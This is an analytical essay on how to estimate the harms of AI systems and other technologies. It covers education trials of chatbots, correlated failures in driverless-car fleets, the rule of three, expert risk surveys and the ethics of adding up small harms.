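In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. They randomly assigned whole classrooms to one of three groups for four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took a closed-book exam on similar problems. During practice, one group had only books and notes. Another had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The third had a version of the same chatbot that held the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints but not the answer.

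| Group | Practice score, out of 100 | Exam score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The chatbot that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 percent and barely changed exam scores, so it avoided the harm but didn't help students learn. A school that used practice scores as a surrogate outcome would mistake the first chatbot's harm for a benefit and greatly overestimate the benefit of the second.

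When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Its mistakes don't seem to explain the exam results, though, because students did not do clearly worse on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. The likelier cause is that students often just asked for the answer, which let them skip the thinking that practice is for. Surveys would not have revealed the harm, because students who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less.

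### Replications and failures to replicate

Liu, Christian and colleagues repeated the test on American adults with a newer model, GPT-5, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). One group had an assistant for 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning for three more. That group solved 57 percent of the last three, against 74 percent for people who never had AI. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and the assistant could solve those problems for people who couldn't. This removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the other, so the remaining groups were no longer alike.

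The researchers fixed this in a second experiment by screening people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group at 71 percent and the others at 77. That is still a measurable loss after about ten minutes of help, but nobody knows whether it lasts until the next day.

Other trials have found the reverse. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test and still led a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time looking for information, so AI seems to have taken over work that wasn't teaching them much.

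*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) found that encouraging students at a Chilean university to use a course chatbot had no effect on their midterm scores, but emails showing them how to use it as a tutor raised their final exam scores. *One Click Away* reports small gains from a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where the AI tutor coached students without giving answers.

The table gives all these results in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are. An effect of 0.2 would move an average student past about 8 percent of the class.

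| Trial | What the treated group had | Effect on a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain chatbot | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Chatbot that gave hints | −0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Assistant that gave answers | −0.20 |
| Contractor and Reyes | AI access while learning a topic | +0.25 |
| Gallegos | Advice on using a chatbot that everyone had | +0.21 |
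| *One Click Away* | AI tutor that coached | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |

The pattern fits the rule that AI harms learning when it does the part of the work that students learn from, but the rule has exceptions. In one of the other trials surveyed in a July version of Contractor and Reyes's paper, unrestricted AI tutoring raised unaided exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access made no significant difference.

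Some failures to replicate a harm are weak evidence because the studies were too small. UMass Amherst describes a comparison of two economics classes that found no measurable effect of AI on exams. One class had 29 students who could use AI, and the other had 28 who could not. With classes that small, the researchers could reliably detect only effects of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger. They would usually have missed the harm that Bastani and colleagues found, which was a quarter of that size.

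### Harm to people who never used the AI

An ordinary trial gives AI to some people, withholds it from others and compares the two groups. The comparison works only if the people without AI live as they would if nobody had it, which isn't the case when AI users drain a resource that both groups share.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers in a town solve ten problems a week with help from a local forum. AI helps its users solve two more than their neighbors, but the forum decays as people leave it:

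| Share of programmers using AI | Problems solved by non-users | Problems solved by users | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | – | 10 |
| 25% | 9 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 75% | 7 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 100% | – | 8 | 8 |

A trial inside any one town would correctly find that programmers who use AI solve two more problems a week than those who don't. Yet the more programmers use AI, the fewer problems the town solves as a whole. Each programmer is still better off using it, whatever the others do, so nobody has a reason to stop.

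A saturation design measures the loss to bystanders by randomizing twice. Researchers randomly assign each town or firm a share of people who will get the AI, such as none, a quarter or a half, and then randomly choose who gets it. Comparing users with non-users in the same town gives the direct effect. Comparing non-users in high-share towns with people in towns that have no AI gives the effect on bystanders. Crépon and colleagues (2013) did this for a job-placement service across 235 French labor markets. Job seekers who received the service found work faster, but partly by displacing others in the same area who didn't.

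Gallegos measured one kind of spillover in Chile by asking students who had not received the emails whether friends had passed on the advice. But the treated share was the same throughout the course, so his design could not show how results would change if more students had the advice. Sometimes the people affected have a different role from the people treated. FutureEd reports on an experiment in Turkey that followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students to see how teachers' use of AI affected teaching. A trial that tested only the teachers would miss any effect on their students. Alp Sungu, who worked on this experiment and on the earlier trial with Bastani, thinks that teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with too little input of their own.

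Saturation designs need many towns, because the number of towns matters more than the number of people. A hundred thousand users in four towns amount to four observations of what a town is like with AI. These designs also don't work when everyone uses the same resource. Stack Overflow serves the whole world, so Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had to compare it with sites in other languages.

### Heavy users and light users

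Without a randomized experiment, researchers often look for a dose-response pattern, in which more use goes with more harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from an online mathematics platform to compare problems that a chatbot can easily solve with problems that it can't. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on the easily solved problems fell by 31 percent in high school, 27 percent in college and 9 percent in middle school. It did not change in fifth grade. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were the cause, since older students can use it more freely.

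The pattern also disappeared in supervised tests, where students couldn't use AI. It should have remained if students had become quicker at mathematics. When supervised students later met the same types of problem, their retention had fallen by about 25 percent. The estimate comes from a logistic model, so this is probably a fall in the odds of a correct answer, which would take a student from 70 percent right to about 64 percent. The evidence is good for an observational study, but it cannot rule out other changes that affected older students more, such as the aftermath of school closures.

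The usual weakness of dose-response evidence is that people choose their own dose. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had the assistant and said they mostly asked it for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, compared with 76 percent for those who used it for hints and 89 percent for those who didn't use it. Use of the assistant doesn't explain this whole pattern, because the group that never had one solved only 77 percent, and people who ignored the assistant had much the same experience as that group. The 12-point difference between them must come mostly from the kind of person who turns down help. The same sorting, in the other direction, probably explains some of the low score among people who asked for answers.

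Harm can also lead to use. People may talk to a chatbot more because they are lonely. To tell whether the AI use is causing the harm, researchers can randomize how much people use the AI, or look for differences in use that people didn't choose, such as those that arise because employers' contracts began on different dates.

### Trajectory neglect

In their position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use the term "trajectory neglect" for the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use, when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Their example is a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that others can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would approve them all, but over many sessions the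 person may find it harder to consider any other explanation.

Li and colleagues give three reasons why gradual harm is neglected. It involves no striking event that attracts attention, its causes are hard to separate from the rest of the user's life, and measuring it requires deciding in advance what counts as harm and how long to watch for it. They add that repeated use is not itself harmful. Practice also involves repetition, and in one study people who talked to AI companions over a week felt less lonely afterward. Changes in a person are not always harmful either, since good advice is meant to change what people do. An analyst therefore has to name a specific bad outcome and then test whether the AI makes it more likely.

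In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assignments made no significant difference to the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not randomized the amount of use, so it is unclear whether heavy use caused the worse outcomes or resulted from them.

Li and colleagues argue for looking for gradual harms, but they don't estimate how much harm there is. They acknowledge that social media can only suggest mechanisms to test in chatbots. Their standard also applies to reassuring evidence, so a developer who has checked thousands of single answers and found nothing wrong has learned very little about the effects of a year of daily use.

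### When a lost skill is no loss

Few people today can navigate by the stars or do long division quickly, and hardly anyone suffers for it. A sceptic can argue that losing the ability to read scans unaided would be similarly harmless, since patients need the doctor and the software to do well together. Research on earlier tools gives this view some support. Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies of calculators in schools and found that calculators did not hinder the development of mathematical skills, although results were mixed when students took tests without them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the few findings of skill loss from AI with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way.

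The argument can hold even if the Polish drop, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, was permanent and entirely due to AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which the software raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain adds to the old rate, doctors using the software would find adenomas in 36.5 percent of patients, and a clinic would have a higher overall detection rate than before AI once it used the software in more than 43 percent of examinations. If the gain adds only to the lower rate, the clinic would need to use the software in more than 74 percent of examinations. With the software always on, patients would be better off in either case.

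The sceptic's case depends on the tool staying available, so it is weaker for a clinic whose supplier might raise its prices or go out of business. It is also weaker where people need the skill to check the tool. A student who can't do the mathematics can't tell which of a chatbot's answers are wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes on school problems than GPT-4 did in 2023, so their answers need less checking, but people also get less practice at spotting the mistakes that remain.

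How much to spend on keeping people in practice depends partly on how quickly a skill comes back. If the Norwegian result is right, experienced doctors who give up the software do about as well as before, so a hospital could probably manage the change. Someone who trained entirely with the software might need years to learn what those doctors already knew. Trainees are therefore the people most worth testing without AI, and they need a comparison group now, while some hospitals still train people without it.

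## Estimating rare failures of a whole system

A system-wide failure, unlike skill loss, may give no warning. Crash rates are little help in estimating this risk because they are averages, and a fleet whose cars fail one at a time can have the same average as one whose cars all fail together.

### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose a company runs 10,000 driverless cars, and each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stalling in the road on any given day. On average, one car stalls a day.

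If the cars stall for unrelated reasons, a flat battery here and a dirty sensor there, the chance that exactly k of them stall on the same day is very close to

e^(−1) / k!

which is the Poisson formula for rare, independent events that average one a day. No car stalls on 37 percent of days, and one car stalls on another 37 percent. A day with more than ten stalled cars would come about once in 270,000 years.

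Now suppose the cars can stall only because of a fault in the software they all run, and that this fault has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each day. Each car is as reliable as before, and the average is still one stall a day. But all 10,000 cars now stall at once, about once every 27 years.

| | Unrelated faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average stalls per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a whole year without a stall | Practically zero | 96% |
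| Likely worst day in 27 years | 6 or 7 cars | 10,000 cars |
| More than ten cars in one day | Once in 270,000 years | Once in 27 years |

Someone who compared the two fleets after a year would almost always prefer the second one, because it would have a perfect record.

The difference matters only because harm grows faster than the number of stalled cars. A tow truck can clear one stalled car, but 10,000 stalled cars would block the tow trucks too. If each stall only made a passenger late, the two fleets would be equally bad and an analyst could ignore the correlation.

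Real fleets lie somewhere in between. Nuclear engineers, concerned that backup pumps might fail together, estimate what fraction of failures have a common cause and call it the beta factor. If a tenth of each car's risk came from the shared fault, the whole fleet would stop about once in 270 years. If a hundredth did, it would stop about once in 2,700 years. In both cases the daily record would look like the first fleet's, with about one stall a day.

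### What a clean year can rule out

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, explained a shortcut for records with no events in them, now known as the rule of three. If an event has chance p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95 percent upper limit. If the true chance of failure were any higher, n trials without a failure would have been less than 5 percent likely.

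The hard part is deciding what counts as a trial. All the trips on one day use the same software, so for a shared fault they amount to one trial, a fleet-day. A year without a stoppage is therefore only 365 trials, which puts the upper limit on the chance of a stoppage at 3/365, or 0.8 percent a day. At that rate the whole fleet would stop three times a year. If each of the 10,000 cars makes 20 trips a day, counting every trip as a separate trial would give 73 million trials a year and a misleading upper limit of 1 in 24 million per trip. Showing with the same confidence that the fleet stops no more than once in 27 years would take 82 years without a stoppage.

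Adding cars doesn't help, since a fleet of 20,000 accumulates fleet-days no faster than a fleet of 10,000. Operating in ten cities helps with local causes such as a power cut, because each city-day is then a separate trial, but it doesn't help with a fault in software that all ten cities share.

Even counting fleet-days may overstate the number of trials. Many shared faults need a trigger, and a year without a large power cut contains no trials of how the fleet handles one. The rule also holds only if the chance of failure stays the same, but operators keep changing the software and adding cars. However, 3/n is only an upper bound, so an analyst with good evidence from simulations or deliberate tests can reasonably settle on a lower number, and should then say that it rests on that evidence.

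### Fleets that stopped

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a hearing the following March. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

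This could happen without a fault in any single car. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had set up these checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came faster than the staff could answer them.

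A backlog of this kind grows quickly once it starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars normally send 10. If a power cut raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 cars a minute. After half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and a newly stuck car waits 15 minutes in the road. Below 40 requests a minute there would have been hardly any sign of trouble, so the smaller outages were poor evidence about a larger one.

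At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars. Outside analysts need that number most, because it largely determines how big an outage the fleet can handle. The company has since given its cars more information about regional outages so that they cross dark signals "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it may also allow a few crossings that a person would have stopped.

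Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. An earthquake, flood or fire could do the same, so the fleet is most likely to stall on the days when ambulances and fire engines most need the roads. Multiplying the average harm of a stalled car by the number of cars would not account for this timing.

The other large stoppage was in Wuhan, China, on the night of March 31, 2026. At least 100 driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police suspected a system failure, but that description is too vague to help anyone judge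 whether another fleet has the same weakness.

Two stoppages allow a very rough estimate. Even if they were the only ones in ten fleet-years of large-scale service, which is probably generous to the industry, each fleet would stop about once every five years. That is more than five times as often as in the invented example.

### Closed freeway lanes

All the cars in a fleet can also share a fault that shows up in only a few at a time. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and had begun to bring them back by late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). Between the pause and the return, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

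After the recall, cars still entered closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6. On November 9 three more did so at one closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day a car drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

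According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo then filed two recalls, each of which seems to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed lanes, and in late November Waymo still had no permanent remedy beyond keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it on November 6.

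The closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in an injury crash rate. A better measure would be the number of times cars enter a closed lane per closure they meet. Outsiders know that cars did this 11 times in 40 days, but not how many closures they met.

A repair to a shared fault may not work. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a similar case, in which NHTSA is investigating whether an update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix. When an operator announces a repair, the analyst should probably restart the count of incident-free days.

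The response to a shared fault also affects the whole fleet. California's order covers one state, but Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market, the second such halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that China stopped issuing new licenses for autonomous vehicles after the Wuhan incident. A sudden withdrawal is a nuisance while few people depend on these cars. In a city that had cut its night buses because driverless taxis were cheap, it would itself be a system-wide failure, even if every car were parked safely.

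### The outages of November 2026

The computer outages that month are a harder case, because it isn't clear that they had anything in common. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, go through them for the Associated Press:

| Date | Organization | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools failed worldwide, partly because of a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
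| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug delayed payments |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update interrupted the App Store and other services |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified network went down during maintenance |

The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. The connection to AI is indirect. AI tools have been finding security flaws in widely used software, including PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Organizations then hurry to install patches, and a hurried patch can break something. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned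 only scheduled routine maintenance.

One official's statement about one of the outages is weak evidence that AI is making them more common. Large organizations often have outages, and reporters look for more after the first two or three. To test whether hurried patches are to blame, researchers could check whether outages that begin with a security patch have become more frequent since AI started finding flaws in bulk, while other outages have not. Even if hurried patches do cause more outages, they might be worth it, because an unpatched flaw leaves every user of the software open to attack.

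Microsoft's defect shows that a system with a clean record can still fail badly. The company began deploying the faulty fix over the summer, and the failure came in November. If the fix had run for 100 days without trouble, the failure rate could still have been as high as about one a month, by the rule of three. The failure affected customers worldwide, and Claims Journal has reported insurance losses of between $100 million and $700 million.

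### Many users, one model

Organizations that use the same software have long shared its faults. With AI they may also share errors of judgment, because thousands of them may now rely on one model to assess a scan or a job application. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shared failure. In the first, a flaw in one widely adopted model affects hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. In the second, different models fail together because their developers used similar data or designs.

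They also criticize the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A smaller model that hospitals or power grids rely on heavily could do more damage than a larger one that few institutions depend on, but the smaller model would fall below the threshold.

Dividing users among suppliers helps protect them against all losing service at once. Suppose 40 clinics use the same diagnostic program, which has a 2 percent chance of failing badly each year. All 40 lose it together about once in 50 years. If four suppliers with the same failure rate each serve ten clinics, some group of ten loses its program about every 12 or 13 years. Failures are more frequent, but the other 30 clinics can take the affected patients.

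That protection depends on the suppliers' faults being unrelated, and there is reason to doubt that they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random picks among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

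Some of that agreement probably comes from the questions, since people also tend to pick the same tempting wrong answers. Agreement on a multiple-choice test is also weak evidence that clinics would fail on the same day. But the result matters to anyone who plans to use one model to check another. Suppose each of two models misses 1 cancer in 20. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same cancer 1 time in 400. If the second model misses half of the cancers that the first one missed, both miss the same cancer 1 time in 40, which is ten times as often. A hospital can measure this overlap by running both models on old scans whose outcomes it knows.

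Sharing a model can do harm even when nothing fails. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms choosing between a ranking algorithm and their own judgment. Even when the algorithm is more accurate for either firm alone, the two firms together can make worse hires if both use it, because both then pass over the same good candidates.

A city that splits its licenses between the safest driverless operator and a weaker one accepts more ordinary crashes each year in return for protection against a failure that affects all of one operator's cars at once. The value of that protection depends on how likely such a failure is, which nobody knows.

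### Asking experts

Analysts often ask experts to estimate the probability of catastrophes that have never happened, because there is no record to which they can apply the rule of three. Structured expert judgment collects these estimates by a fixed procedure that limits the influence of loud or senior people. In the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, experts first give ranges for quantities whose true values the analyst knows. If their "90 percent" ranges contain the truth only half the time, the analyst gives their later answers less weight. The Delphi method instead collects answers anonymously, shows the experts one another's answers and reasons, and asks again.

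*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the largest recent expert survey of this kind for AI. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, then assuming that they would add "pragmatic" ones.

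The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks the experts rated most severe. The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
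| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks came out at 10 percent or higher. With pragmatic safeguards, five were still above 10 percent, and none fell below 5 percent.

The intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty. They show roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but the whole sample could be wrong in the same direction. Individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

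The averages may be too high. Some of the experts volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts rated only risks within their expertise, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. In earlier forecasting research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records did. By the study's own comparison, its results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, which is loose agreement. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but for much worse disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people.

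The estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A wave of online fraud costing $100 billion would count as catastrophic, as would a pandemic that killed a million people, so the 21 percent figure does not refer to pandemics alone.

The percentages can't be added up either. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If the risks tended to occur together, it could be as low as the largest single estimate, about 21.5 percent. The researchers warn that the risks are probably correlated and that they never asked for the combined chance. As with the two fleets, not knowing the correlation leaves the total uncertain, here by a factor of four.

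Experience so far can't show whether the experts are right. A five-year chance of 21.5 percent is about 4.7 percent a year, and four years without a catastrophe would rule out, at the 95 percent level, only chances above about 53 percent a year. The estimates help rank the risks and give a reason not to count them as zero. But they are too broad to answer a question about a particular deployment, such as how often a taxi fleet would stop, which the experts weren't asked.

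### Building an estimate from a chain of causes

The alternative to asking for one number is to break the event into steps and estimate each of them. Take the chance that a stalled fleet delays emergency crews in San Francisco after an earthquake badly enough to cost lives:

1. A large earthquake strikes in a given year. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2014 that the Bay Area had a 72 percent chance of one of magnitude 6.7 or more within 30 years, which is about 4 percent a year.
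2. It cuts power or phone networks across much of the city. Say 50 percent.
3. The fleet then stalls in the road. Say 30 percent, given what happened in December 2025 and the changes Waymo has made since.
4. The stalled cars delay crews long enough that someone dies. Say 50 percent.

The chance that the whole chain occurs is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.3 percent a year. The first figure comes from data, and the other three are placeholders. If each placeholder could be half or double its stated value, the result could be anywhere from 0.04 to 2.4 percent.

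That range is wide, but splitting the estimate into steps shows where better information would narrow it. Cutting a few hundred cars off from their remote staff on a closed site could test the third step. Experts are probably also better at judging a single step, such as how often phone networks survive an earthquake, than the whole disaster.

Each figure has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If the third step used the rate at which cars stall on an ordinary day, 1 in 10,000, instead of 30 percent, the answer would be 3,000 times too small.

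A chain also leaves out any failure nobody thought of. The *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 report for US nuclear regulators, used this method and put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect fewer than one meltdown, but there had been at least five. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the study examined two American plants and one of the five reactors was a Soviet design at Chernobyl. But three were at Fukushima in Japan, where a single tsunami flooded the backup generators and the cores melted within days of one another.

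An estimate from a chain is therefore better read as a lower bound if its individual figures are sound, while the Delphi averages may be closer to an upper bound. An analyst who has both can use the range between them in a break-even analysis, which only requires working out whether the true chance is above or below a certain point.

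## Putting both sides on one scale

For one medical program, an analyst may now have an estimate of deaths prevented, a trend in doctors' unaided skill and a rough chance of a shared fault. These are measured in different units, fall in different decades and affect different people. To subtract one from another, the analyst must convert them to a common unit, and much of the disagreement about risk-risk tradeoffs is over which conversion rates are fair and whether to use any.

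### Deaths, healthy years and dollars

Deaths are the simplest unit, and they work well for an offset such as the driver's airbag. But a count of deaths leaves out injuries and weighs the death of a child the same as the death of a ninety-year-old.

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a score for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as death. Ten years with a condition that scores 0.7 equal seven QALYs. Researchers get the scores from surveys, for example by asking how many years of life people would give up to be rid of the condition. QALYs allow comparisons between a burn and a cancer, but saving a disabled person's life counts for fewer QALYs because their remaining years score below 1. For this reason, US law bars Medicare from using a cost per QALY as its threshold for coverage.

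Economists convert risks of death into money through the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation currently uses this figure, which it adjusts each year for prices and incomes (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). Economists infer such values mostly from the extra pay that workers get in dangerous jobs. The value isn't a price at which anyone would agree to die, and it provides little information about risks that people never chose.

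Agencies also disagree about how much weight to give different people's deaths. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, adopted guidance valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, but has since withdrawn it. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the approach.

The choice of unit can make a harm disappear. The British estimate for breast screening was 43 deaths prevented and 129 women overdiagnosed. The table adds invented values of 12 QALYs gained for each prevented death and half a QALY, or $300,000, lost for each overdiagnosis.

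| Unit | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 43 | None counted |
| QALYs | 516 | 64.5 |
| Money | $611 million | $39 million |

A reader who distrusts the invented half-QALY loss per overdiagnosis can instead calculate the break-even point. Screening produces a net gain in QALYs unless each overdiagnosis takes away more than 516 ÷ 129, or four, healthy years. A patient or doctor can judge whether unneeded surgery and radiation are that bad more easily than they can judge a net total of 451.5 QALYs.

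### A table or a single number

If one option is better on every kind of harm, the analyst doesn't need an exchange rate between harms. If every plausible rate favors the same option, combining the harms into a single number is fine. A table that lists unlike harms separately is better when the result depends on the rate, or when the analysis includes a harm, such as lost privacy, that has no agreed rate. The analyst can then add the rate at which the choice would flip, as with the four healthy years.

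Some harms seem impossible to compare only because the analyst hasn't traced them to their effects on people. Doctors' loss of skill, for example, matters mainly because of its effect on patients. Suppose a clinic performs 5,000 colonoscopies a year and loses its software for one week. If unaided doctors find adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients, as in the Polish study, they would miss adenomas in about six more patients that week. Those six should be counted in the same row as the adenomas that the software finds. This figure omits the doctors' weaker ability to catch the software's mistakes, which needs its own estimate.

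Readers can also overlook parts of a table, because they tend to give more weight to rows in dollars. In October 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed relaxing emission rules for some oil and gas wells. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) lists the gains through 2050 in dollars in one table and the added emissions in another. Farber (2026) argues more generally in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that agencies now repealing rules overlook key benefits of those rules.

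### Small chances among many people

Suppose an AI system used by a billion people gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm each year. That is 100,000 cases a year. The pattern would be hard to notice, since a doctor with 2,000 patients, all of them users, would see one case every five years on average.

Multiplying by the number of users also magnifies uncertainty. If a developer follows 3,000 users for a year and sees no case of a harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, or a million cases among a billion users. The true number could also be zero. Benefits multiply in the same way, so a system that gives each of those billion users a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of having a fatal illness detected in time would save 100,000 people a year.

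In these calculations, a few people suffer a grave harm and the rest suffer none. If a system instead wastes one minute of each user's day, every user suffers a small harm. With a billion users, the lost time adds up to about 1,900 years a day, or 24 lifetimes of 80 years. Is losing that much time as bad as 24 deaths?

### Headaches and lives

The philosopher John Taurek thought such totals were meaningless. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) he argued that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. Each person feels only their own pain, so nobody experiences the total.

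T. M. Scanlon's example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) has persuaded many more people. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now means cutting off a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that we must rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

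Alastair Norcross defended adding up harms across people in "Comparing Harms" (1997). Most people would agree that one death is less bad than some very large number of people being paralyzed. That many cases of paralysis are less bad than a far larger number of people each losing a foot, and so on in small steps down to headaches. If "worse than" carries over from step to step, enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step fails or deny that "worse than" carries over, as some philosophers do.

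Norcross also pointed to speed limits. A lower national limit would save lives and only make drivers' trips longer, yet few people think it is wrong not to have one. Scanlon's defenders can reply that each driver gets the convenience along with the risk, while Jones gets nothing in return for his shocks. Scanlon accepts that a company may build transmitters knowing that some workers will probably be hurt, if it takes proper care. But a worker injured while building a transmitter is in as much pain as Jones, and it is hard to explain why his claim should weigh less because nobody knew in advance who would be hurt.

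In 2014, Alex Voorhoeve proposed a compromise in which lesser harms count against a grave one only if they are serious enough to be comparable with it. Many lost hands could then outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. The drawback is that adding a third option can reverse the ranking of the other two.

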